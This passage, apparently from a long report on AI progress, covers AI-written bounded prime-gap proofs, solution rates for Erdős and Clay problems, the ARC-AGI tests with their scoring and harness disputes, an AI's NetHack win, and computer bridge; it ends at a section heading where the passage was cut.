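Of these problems, the twin prime conjecture has the best-known measure of partial progress, which is the smallest number B for which someone has proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most B. Lowering B to 2 would prove the conjecture.

In 2013, Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 70 million, the first such bound. The Polymath project, an open collaboration, reduced it to 4,680, James Maynard to 600, and Polymath again to 246 in 2014. The bound stayed at 246 for twelve years, until a series of improvements within about a week in 2026. Stadlmann (2026) proved 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*, with no AI use disclosed. The company Axiom Math reached 212, Anthropic 188 and GPT-6 Astra 186, the last in OpenAI's *Improved short gaps between primes*. The lowest of these bounds, 182, comes from *Prime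 gaps at most 182* (2026), which GPT-6 Astra wrote when prompted by Romyar Sharifi. According to MathWorld's *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, the Lean check of the 186 proof assumes two established estimates and leaves some numerical calculations to a separate program.

All these proofs use a pattern of k numbers that can be shifted along the number line. Shifted by n, the pattern 0, 2, 6 becomes n, n + 2, n + 6. Some patterns are useless, such as 0, 2, 4, because one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always divisible by 3. If a pattern contains at least two primes at infinitely many positions, then infinitely many pairs of primes are no further apart than the pattern's first and last numbers. OpenAI's pattern has 40 numbers and runs from 0 to 186.

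To find such positions, mathematicians give each n a weight w(n) that is never negative and is larger where the numbers in the pattern have few small factors. They then try to prove that

Σ w(n) × (number of primes in the pattern at n − 1) > 0.

If the sum is positive, at least one term must be positive, and the pattern contains two or more primes at that position. The weights come from a *sieve*, a method that sorts numbers by their small divisors.

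In Maynard's version, the weighted average number of primes in a pattern of k numbers is M/4, where M depends only on k. The average must exceed 1, so M must exceed 4. Lewulis gives lower bounds for M of about 1.39 for k = 2, 2.01 for k = 5 and 3.99 for k = 53, and the lower bound first exceeds 4 at k = 54. Polymath's refinements reduced the required pattern size to 50 numbers, which gave the prime-gap bound of 246, and OpenAI's reduced it to 40 numbers.

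Proving the twin prime conjecture with this sieve requires a pattern of k = 2 numbers, for which the average is only about 0.35 primes. The Elliott–Halberstam conjecture, an unproved statement about how evenly primes are distributed, would halve the threshold from 4 to 2. Then k = 5 would just suffice, and the pattern 0, 2, 6, 8, 12 would show that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 12. A stronger form of the conjecture would lower that bound to 6. Proving the Riemann hypothesis hardly helps, because the sieve needs information about the distribution of primes only on average, and a theorem from 1965 already supplies nearly the same information in that form.

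Proving a bound below 6 runs into a different difficulty, the *parity barrier*. Divisibility by small numbers doesn't reveal whether a number has an odd or an even number of prime factors. Suppose somebody deleted every n for which n and n + 2 both have an odd number of prime factors or both have an even number. All twin primes would disappear, since a prime has exactly one prime factor, but the sieve's averages would look the same, so no argument that uses only those averages can prove that twin primes exist. Among n, n + 2 and n + 6, two numbers must always match in this respect, which is why a bound of 6 is still conceivable.

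The bound on prime gaps can keep falling without bringing a proof of the twin prime conjecture any closer. Weijie Su, the OpenAI researcher who directed the work on 186, told 韩 (2026), in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, that the result was not a major mathematical breakthrough and that finer numerical optimisation would not remove the parity barrier. The size of an improvement is also a poor measure of the effort involved, since lowering the bound from 188 to 186 took Su more work than lowering it from 246 to 188.

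The score for the Riemann hypothesis misled in the opposite direction, staying flat until a few weeks before the proof.

### Solution rates for collections of problems

A collection of problems can give a rate of solution even when no single problem has a useful score. From 2000 to 2025, mathematicians solved one of the seven problems on the Clay list, the Poincaré conjecture. Each open problem therefore had about a 0.6% chance of being solved per year (its hazard). Six were open at the start of 2026, and two of them, Navier-Stokes and Riemann, were solved during the year. That is a hazard of 33%, but the sample is tiny, and the four problems still open may well be harder.

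In larger collections, it can be hard to tell which problems are still open. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom replied that the model had found existing papers that solved them. He had listed the problems as open only because he did not know of a solution.

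In a January 2026 paper, Google DeepMind researchers reported running a Gemini-based system on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. It resolved 13, but eight of those already had solutions in the literature. That left five apparently new solutions, or 0.7% of the problems attempted. Counting all 13 as new would have overstated the rate of new proofs by a factor of 2.6. Any monthly total also needs to separate new proofs from existing ones, which requires a literature search for each problem. Epoch AI avoids some of this work by limiting its list of open problems to questions that specialists have seriously attempted and whose answers a program can check.

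The pace has clearly risen since then, but it is hard to say by how much. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that OpenAI announced ten results on 1 August, hundreds of papers on 6 October and three more results on 26 October. The 6 October release had 722 manuscripts, and OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day. 凤凰网 groups the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, close to Quanta's count of 377. Estimating the chance that an open problem is solved in a given period would also require knowing how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. The figures also mix famous conjectures with questions that perhaps a dozen people had considered.

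### Whether the rest will fall soon

The best argument for expecting more solutions soon is that experts have misjudged which problems need new ideas, as they did with the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In October, an OpenAI model proved that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception to the Riemann hypothesis, do not exist. The proof was eight pages long, and Ben Green of Oxford shortened it to five. Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, concluded that many unsolved problems are obvious relative to AI.

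VP ≠ VNP is a similar case. Neither AI proof uses Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme Ketan Mulmuley had built to attack a closely related question about permanents and determinants.

Aaronson takes the possibility of a quick proof of P ≠ NP seriously but won't guess whether it will take a day or a year. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson recalls that a dinner companion asked, the night before the Riemann announcement, whether a proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. Aaronson replied that one could no longer be sure of such things.

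On the other side, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow said in June that nobody had a viable approach to P versus NP. Su says the same of twin primes. These objections are stronger than a general sense that the problems are hard, because the barriers are theorems. But those theorems rule out only certain methods of proof. John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec got past the parity barrier in 1998 on a different question, proving that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴, by adding information that an ordinary sieve lacks. AI systems could find something similar for twin primes, and they have already surprised people who thought they knew what a proof would require.

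Fortnow's remark is also older than the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. With it, Fortnow suggested that challengers first try to prove that SAT, the standard logic problem in NP, has no quadratic-time algorithm. Such a proof would be a good early warning, since the claim is far weaker than P ≠ NP, but Fortnow predicted that challengers would fail at that too.

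## The ARC Prize and its hidden test sets

Unlike a conjecture, a test with many questions allows partial scores. One of the most closely watched such tests is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Contest entrants passed the 85% target on its second version in 2026. The $700,000 grand prize for the third version, a collection of small video games, is still unclaimed.

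Chollet introduced the puzzles in a paper called *On the Measure of Intelligence*. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, the paper defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. By this definition, a program that needs millions of practice games to master chess is very skilled but has not shown much intelligence. A test of intelligence therefore has to use tasks that are new to everyone who takes it. It also shouldn't reward general knowledge, so Chollet's puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry.

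### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. Here is a much smaller made-up one, in which letters stand for red, blue, yellow and green and dots are empty cells:

```
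Example 1               Example 2               Test

R R . .     B B . .     Y . . .     . . . .     . . . R
R . . .  →  B . . .     Y . . .  →  . . . .     G G . .  →  ?
. . . B     . . . .     . . G G     . . Y Y     . G G .
. . . .     . . . .     . . G G     . . Y Y     . . . .
```

The first example fits several rules, such as keeping the shape in the upper left or turning the remaining shape blue. The second example rules out both, because the remaining shape is in the lower right and turns yellow. Keeping the larger shape and giving it the smaller one's colour fits both examples. Under that rule, the answer is the green zigzag recoloured red, with every other cell empty.

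In the contest, a system gets two attempts at each test grid, and one of them must be right in every cell. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, the original version, and about five minutes on one from ARC-AGI-2. The Foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the puzzles, which for ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two testers solved each one. The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average individual's score at only 76% on the first version and 60% on the second, well below the 85% target.

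### What the grand prize required

Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024. Anyone can download its public puzzles. The Foundation tests commercial models on a *semi-private set*, which it has to send to the companies' computers. It makes the companies agree not to keep the data but accepts that some of it may leak over time. The contest uses a separate *private set*, which only a few trusted people can see.

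To reach the target, a system had to solve 85% of the private puzzles on the contest website, Kaggle, without an internet connection. This excluded commercial models such as GPT and Claude, which run only on their makers' servers. The computing limit was about $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Entrants also had to publish their code under a licence that lets anyone reuse it.

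The rules changed in 2026, the last year of the ARC-AGI-2 contest. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize would go to the top score whatever it was, with $425,000 for first place and a separate bonus for reaching 85%. A team could therefore have won with 40%, so the award alone doesn't show that anyone met the original target. But Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams did meet it, scoring above 85%, and that they shared a bonus of $150,000, although the rules had offered $200,000 to the first team alone.

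### Scores on the first two versions

| Test | Date | Contest systems | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | About 20% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Early 2024 | About 34% | – |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Late 2024 | 53.5% | 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing (o3 preview) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 2.5% (the 2024 winner, retested) | 3.0% (o3) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Late 2025 | 24.03% | 54% (Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness) |
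| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2026 | – | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | 91.25% | – |

The 2020 winner tried combinations of hand-written operations, such as rotating or recolouring a shape, until one fitted the examples. Similar methods dominated the contests for another three years. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), but the added size barely helped, and the best score was still only about 34%.

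Then the leading teams began using *test-time training*, in which a model briefly retrains on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. A system can turn two or three examples into many by rotating them or swapping their colours. A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 contest this way with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, reached 55.5% but did not publish its code, so it was not eligible for a prize.

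In December 2024, Chollet reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on the semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. o3 is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. The higher score exceeded 85%, but o3 was a closed commercial model running far beyond the contest's budget. Chollet called the result a breakthrough but cautioned that the test "is not an acid test for AGI" (artificial general intelligence), as quoted in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The version of o3 that OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting.

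ARC-AGI-2 came out on 24 March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or apply them in sequence. The released o3 dropped to 3% and the ARChitects' system to 2.5%. The test's designers treat anything under 5% as noise. A team from NVIDIA won that year's contest with 24.03%, at about 20 cents a puzzle. A month later the company Poetiq reached 54% with software that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its answers. That cost $30 a puzzle, about 70 times the contest limit.

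Commercial models had reached the mid-80s by early 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, and contest entrants caught up later that year. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25% on hidden puzzles. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) both report the result, which was announced on 4 December 2026. The 85% target on ARC-AGI-2 had stood for about 20 months. Nobody claimed the earlier prize for 85% on ARC-AGI-1 before the Foundation moved on to the harder puzzles, though a system that scores 91% on those would very probably have won it.

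It is less clear that these systems are intelligent in Chollet's sense. Hiding the test puzzles doesn't stop developers from training on millions of similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper gives some evidence that this has happened. The puzzle files store colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta although nobody had given it the code, so it had apparently seen a lot of ARC data. The NVIDIA team also trained on artificial puzzles, which the rules allowed. The 2026 result therefore shows that machines can cheaply solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but it is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar kind.

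### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* also objects that solving the early puzzles never requires exploration, because the examples already contain everything the solver needs. ARC-AGI-3, launched on 25 March 2026, consists of games in which the player has to find things out by acting.

Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the rules learnt so far. Nothing moves until the player does, so fast reactions don't help. The Foundation made 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two finished it on their first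 attempt.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs, and time spent thinking is free. For each level,

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI took and h is the human baseline. To find h, the Foundation ranks the testers who completed the level by their number of actions and takes the middle one. An AI that needs twice as many actions as that person gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. (The paper's text says a level can earn at most 115%, but its formula squares the capped number and so allows about 132%.)

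Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, needs twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) ÷ 15 ≈ 32%.

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the AI completed, so playing the early levels well can't make up for leaving later ones unfinished. The overall score is the average over all games.

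A score of 100% is therefore much higher than a typical human would get. Many testers never finished a game, and about half of those who completed a given level used more actions than the baseline. OpenAI estimated from the published game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

When the test came out, no leading model reached 1%. The scores then rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
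|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| Summer | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

### Why the same model scores 70% and 100%

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November. It gets 70.3% with the Foundation's standard harness, which differs from the one used for the 100% score mainly in what a model can remember.

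The standard harness shows the model the game's current state and asks for an action. The model's reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes. But models like Astra do most of their thinking in private reasoning outside the reply, which the harness discards after every move. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the harness also dropped the oldest messages once a game's record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the model could look back at only about 40 pictures.

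The alternative, which the Foundation calls a *provider adapter*, uses the memory features supplied by the model's developer. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and, when the record gets too long, replaces the older part with a summary (*compaction*). With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it produced a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

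GPT-6 Astra showed the same pattern in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best run cost $18,817 with the adapter and $26,098 with the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning setting turned off. That run should have had little private reasoning to preserve, so keeping a usable record of the game probably also matters a great deal.

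The Foundation argues that the standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, so the score reflects the model more than the engineering around it. In one of the Foundation's tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Someone who knows the games can build much of their own understanding into a harness. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that NVIDIA's harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on the public games, but its developers included a short guide to playing them.

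OpenAI defends the adapter by saying that its models train with these memory features and use them in its products. Testing without the features measures the model in a condition that few customers would choose. Any developer can switch them on, and they are general and contain no advice about the games, so the Duke result is a weak argument against them. The human testers whose play sets the baseline could also remember their plans between moves.

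The adapter score is the fairer measure of whether a machine can learn these games as efficiently as people can. The standard score is more useful for comparing companies and following progress, because it goes back to March. But it isn't entirely neutral, since it penalises models whose best thinking happens in private reasoning. It is a mistake to mix the two, as TNW admits its launch coverage did when it set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

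The Foundation now publishes both scores. It called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and found that the model used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. But the games are small and fully predictable, and the Foundation does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### The unclaimed prize and how the contest systems work

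None of these commercial scores qualifies for the $700,000 grand prize, which still requires entries to run without internet access, use limited computing power, have open code and be tested on private games. The passing score is 100%, according to the technology site Noqta. The research company Tufa Labs had the best contest score in the December 2026 results, at 72.56%. The challenge was then a little over eight months old.

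A target of 100% is much stricter than one of 85%. To reach 100%, a system has to finish every level of all 55 private games, because each game's score is capped. A system that failed only the last level of one five-level game would lose a third of that game's score and could get at most 99.4% overall. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% would also have fallen short.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for the puzzles and 75.56% on the public leaderboard for the games. For each puzzle, several copies of a language model work separately, each writing a program that should turn the example inputs into the example outputs. For the made-up puzzle above, such a program might find the shapes, count their cells, delete the smaller one and recolour the other. Each copy runs its program to test it, and a further step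 inspects the results and revises the answers. The system still searches for a program that fits the examples, as in 2020, but a language model now suggests which programs to try.

For the games, Frieder's system guesses the rules and tests each guess with a short burst of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files, which it can read again when the model's working memory fills up. The standard harness lacks this kind of memory. According to Faisal, Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in 2026 with a related idea. They keep a complete history of the model's observations and actions, and let the model search it with code.

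Fitting a capable model into the contest's limits was a large part of the work. Frieder used an open model with 176 billion *parameters*, the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual 16 bits each, they would fill about 350 gigabytes, but the four graphics chips available for the puzzles hold 96 gigabytes in total. Frieder removed some parts of the model and stored much of the rest at three bits per number. The 2025 winner's model had only 4 billion parameters, so some of the rise from 24% to 91% probably came from larger and better open models and from new ways to fit them on cheap hardware.

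Much smaller systems also made progress. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles for less than a hundredth of a cent each.

### ARC-AGI-4 and the shape of the curves

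The Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will test what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that can be solved only with a new idea. The Foundation has also been considering how to test whether AI can improve itself. It intends to replace its tests about once a year, partly because hidden questions leak and partly because it wants to measure whatever people can still do better than machines, though critics may call this moving the goalposts.

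Scores on each version so far have stayed flat for a time and then risen steeply, and the flat scores did not indicate when the rise would start. The best score on ARC-AGI-1 took more than four years to reach 34% and less than one more year to reach 87.5%. On ARC-AGI-2, commercial systems' scores rose from 3% in May 2025 to 54% in December and about 84% by March 2026. ARC-AGI-3 scores with the standard harness rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in under six months.

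Scores follow this pattern partly because of how the tests are made. Designers look for tasks that current models fail, so scores on every new version start near zero. On ARC-AGI-3, the squaring in the formula also hides early progress. A model that finished every level with five times as many actions as the human baseline would score 4%. With twice as many actions it would score 25%, and if it matched the baseline it would score 100%.

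On all three versions of the test, some system scored above 80% within about a year of scores passing about a third. A lower score would have been a poor predictor of such a rise, since ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed between 20% and 34% for roughly four years. Three related tests are too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that a contest system at 72.56% could improve a great deal in 2027. It is much harder to say whether it would reach 100%, because no earlier ARC contest has required a perfect score.

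## NetHack and contract bridge

Unlike the games in ARC-AGI-3, which were new to everyone who tried them, NetHack and contract bridge are old games with plenty of published advice. Both outlasted chess, Go and poker as challenges for machines. The blogger Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won a full game on 21 September 2026, so NetHack is no longer an unmet challenge. Bridge is apparently still open after about 36 years, since there seems to be no public report of a machine team beating champions at the whole game. That conclusion is less certain, because few AI researchers follow bridge and a win might attract little attention.

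### What it takes to win NetHack

NetHack is a free computer game from 1987 in which an adventurer explores a dungeon drawn in letters and symbols. To win, the player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom of the dungeon, carry it back to the top, cross several further worlds and offer it at the right altar (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, 2026). The character then becomes a demigod, so players call winning *ascending*.

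NetHack generates a new dungeon for every game, so players cannot memorise a route. The dungeon has more than 50 levels, and death is permanent. The length of the game makes survival much harder. Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns. A player with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on each turn would survive that long only 2.4% of the time, and would need a risk of no more than about 1 in 54,000 per turn to have an even chance.

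A comparison with Minecraft shows how much permanent death matters in NetHack. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents the single goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and succeeded after 27 hours, but they died 605 times. They could continue because Minecraft puts dead players back into the same world, whereas the first death in NetHack would have ended the attempt.

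### Earlier winners and the 2021 contest

Facebook's AI laboratory made NetHack a research challenge in June 2020, when it released the NetHack Learning Environment, a version of the game that programs can play at high speed. By then, two bots had won the game. Jan Krajíček's BotHack won in about 2015 by following hand-written rules. It took advantage of black puddings, monsters that split in two when hit with iron, and could keep splitting and killing them for the items they left behind. SWAGGINZZZ won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers and, according to Ryan and colleagues, manipulating them with actions that took no game time.

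The game's developers have since removed both tricks. The prediction market *Will an artificial agent ascend in NetHack* quotes a statement that no bot was known to have won version 3.6.6, the one in Facebook's environment. NetHack was therefore "unbeaten" only in its newer versions. If any win by a program counts, machines had met the challenge years before Facebook declared it, but it stood for six years and three months if the win has to come in a current version.

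A contest at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a large machine-learning meeting, asked for a program that could ascend. The organisers ranked entrants by how often they ascended, then by median in-game score. No entry came close to ascending. *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) names the contest winner as AutoAscend, a hand-written bot. The best hand-written entry had a median score roughly three times that of the best neural network. Neural networks that learn by trial and error were at a particular disadvantage, because an agent that keeps dying near the surface never learns what the deeper levels require.

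Jeurissen and colleagues then tried GPT-4 without training it for the game. It could carry out specific instructions but was much weaker than AutoAscend when it had to plan a whole game on its own.

### BALROG's measure of progress

BALROG, a benchmark that tests language models on several games, gives agents partial credit in NetHack. The score is based on the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the agent reached. Each level is matched to the percentage of human games that reached it and went on to win, and the higher percentage is the agent's score. The start of the game counts as 0% and ascension as 100%.

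Early results in BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* were close to zero. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) report later results in *PRO-LONG*, where they also tried the searchable log they had used for ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Harness | NetHack progress |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | BALROG's own | 1.57%, average of 5 games |
| GPT-5.2 | Glyphbox, made for NetHack | 12.56%, best of 37 games |
| GPT-6 Astra | BALROG's own | 20.61%, best of 5 games |
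| GPT-5.6 | PRO-LONG | 25.66%, best of 10 first games |
| GPT-5.6 | PRO-LONG, with memory of earlier games | 40.8%, best of 10 series of 5 games |

These numbers show progress, but they don't form a trend because they mix averages with best results and simple harnesses with elaborate ones. A score of 20% also doesn't mean the program had a 20% chance of winning. People who get deep into the dungeon have usually built up a strong character first, but a program can reach the same level by running down the stairs and then die there.

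The last row needs particular care because each series of five games used a fixed seed, the number from which the game generates its dungeon. The model could therefore apparently learn one dungeon and return to it after dying. GPT-5.6's best score over five games averaged 24.5% with the full log and 13.5% without it.

*Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin et al., 2026) tested learning on fresh dungeons instead. Each model played ten new games, then revised its own notes and tools, and repeated this cycle 40 times. Claude Opus 5.5's mean score rose from about 2,000 game points to about 6,000. The other five models showed no reliable improvement, and GPT-5.6 Sol's mean fell from about 570 to 420. Part of the gain that Fox and colleagues measured may therefore come from remembering a particular dungeon, although the two experiments also used different harnesses.

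### How GPT-6 Astra won

Kenny had built Glyphbox, the harness in the second row of the table, and spent January 2026 watching models struggle with it. Kenny thought then that a model would need a carefully handmade interface to win. In September, Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. The harness let the model send several actions at once, hand tedious work to small programs and keep its notes in files. The model could also consult the game's source code.

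Astra played version 3.6.7 on a public server, which published a record of the game. It nearly won on its first attempt and won on its third. But it got no further than 20.61% in its five leaderboard games, where BALROG's harness gives a model only its last 16 observations and no tools. The ARC-AGI-3 scores have the same kind of gap between harnesses. In NetHack, the gap takes little away from Astra's achievement because Astra wrote the better harness.

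One win in three attempts is weak evidence of reliability. If every attempt had the same chance of winning and Kenny stopped at the first win, a true win rate anywhere from about 1% to 84% would fit the result reasonably well. Astra also played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters. Ryan and colleagues at the software-testing company Antithesis describe earlier machine wins, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons.

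Their own system finds a way to win on nearly 80% of seeds within five minutes. But it searches through possible games, and can apparently go back to an earlier point when a line of play ends in death. This is much easier than surviving a single life, because a fatal mistake wastes only some computing time. Nobody seems to have reported a machine that wins most of its games on the first try, with any character, which would be a clear advance on Astra's win.

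### Why bridge is different from poker

Bridge has four players in two partnerships, and each player gets 13 cards. They first hold an auction, in which each bid is a promise to win a certain number of *tricks* with a certain suit as trumps, or with no trumps. Each player plays one card to a trick, and the highest card of the suit led wins it unless somebody plays a trump. The side that makes the highest bid then tries to win the number of tricks it promised. One of its members, the *declarer*, plays both of that side's hands, with the partner's cards face up on the table as the *dummy*. The other two players defend.

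During the auction, a player sees 13 cards, and the other 39 could be distributed in about 84 quadrillion ways. Once the dummy appears, the declarer and each defender see 26 cards, leaving only 10,400,600 possible arrangements of the rest. The declarer plays both hands on one side, while a defender has to work out what a partner holds and cooperate without speaking.

Bids and cards therefore serve as messages. For example, after an opening bid of one no-trump, most players reply two clubs to ask whether their partner has four hearts or four spades. The reply doesn't show whether they hold clubs themselves. Defenders similarly play an unnecessarily high or low card to show whether they like a suit.

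The laws of bridge allow many bidding codes but forbid secret ones. Opponents can ask what a bid means, and the partnership has to disclose its agreement, though not the cards it holds. Poker players have no partners and never have to explain a bet, so Pluribus, the program that beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019, could learn by playing against copies of itself and did not have to disclose its strategy.

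Two copies of a bridge program could also develop an efficient code through practice, but then they would have to explain it. The meaning of a bid might exist only as a pattern spread across millions of learned numbers. To explain a bid, the program could deal itself random hands, pick out those on which it would make that bid, and describe what they have in common. It isn't clear that a human champion or a referee would find such a description adequate.

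### Zia Mahmood's wager and GIB

In 1990 Zia Mahmood, one of the world's best-known players, bet £1 million that no computer could beat a team of four people of his choosing. Serious matches use teams of four so that each deal can be played at two tables. A team's two pairs sit at different tables and hold opposite sides of the deal, so good cards favour neither team.

Mahmood withdrew the bet, in 1996 by the usual account, when Matthew Ginsberg's program GIB was starting to find expert plays. Machines still haven't met its condition. GIB placed 12th against 34 leading players in a 1998 contest of set problems, but the contest tested only declarer play.

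GIB chooses a card by dealing the unseen cards at random many times, in ways that fit the bidding and play. It solves each deal as if everybody could see all four hands, then picks the card that does best on average. This often works well, but it goes wrong when a player has to guess. Suppose a contract depends on finding a missing queen, and each opponent is equally likely to have it. The solver captures the queen in every imagined deal, so GIB rates this plan at 100% when its real chance is 50%, and would choose it over a plan that works 80% of the time.

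The American Contract Bridge League began an annual computer championship in 1997, hoping to speed up the development of expert programs, according to Levy's *The 9th Annual World Computer-Bridge Championship*. The World Computer-Bridge Championship had nine entrants in 2018, each a team of four identical bots. The opening stage was 32 deals, followed by 64-deal knockout matches. The ACBL reports that the Japanese program Micro Bridge won the 2019 final 120–35. These contests identify the best program but don't measure how far it is from a human champion.

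### NukkAI's match and later work

The closest thing to a test against champions came in March 2022, when the French company NukkAI invited eight of them to Paris. Imperial College London's *AI based on Imperial research beats world champion bridge players* reports that the champions played 800 deals, in 80 sets of ten, against two robot defenders, and that NukkAI's program, NooK, faced the same robots. NooK scored better in 67 of the 80 sets, according to Freethink's *This AI can finally tell humans why we’re losing*. Luck would almost never produce a margin that large between equally good players.

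NooK is thus very probably better than champions at declarer play against those robots. But the match had no bidding, as Fortune (2022) pointed out, and NooK played only the declaring side (ZME Science, 2022), so the match left out the parts of the game that depend on partnership. NooK also never played with or against the champions. The robots were far weaker than champions, and the player who scores best against weak defenders won't necessarily do best against strong ones.

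On the website Bridge Base Online (BBO), an advanced version of GIB averages better scores than the human players in nearly every type of tournament. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* also reports "spectacular progress" by Ben, a newer program that uses neural networks. But most of the humans are ordinary club players. In many of these tournaments, each person also sits with three robots, so GIB has the added advantage of a partner that bids exactly as it does.

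Recent research on learning methods for bridge is mixed. The *Outer-Learning Framework for Playing Multi-Player Trick-Taking Card Games* (2025) describes the effect of deep neural networks on bridge so far as marginal, which may be too pessimistic. In 2020, Tian, Gong and Jiang at Facebook trained a bidding program that beat WBridge5, a former computer champion, by 0.63 match points per deal. But they scored each contract as if everyone played perfectly with all the cards visible, so their program never had to play a card.

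The programs in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) did much worse at full bridge. The researchers used language models to invent algorithms for many games, then had pairs of the resulting programs play WBridge5. Those that searched with invented rules of thumb won about 10 to 16% of deals, and those that searched with a neural network won about 5%. The first group lost around 2,000 points per deal, nearly the value of bidding and making all 13 tricks. One version repeatedly bid contracts it could not make and lost more than 5,000 points per deal.

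These were general game-playing algorithms, so their losses don't show how well a leading language model would play bridge with good tools. No published match seems to test this, and a single match might not be enough to tell. A program that was half a match point per deal better than the champions would still lose a 64-deal match about a quarter of the time if results varied by about six points from deal to deal.

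### Difficulty and neglect

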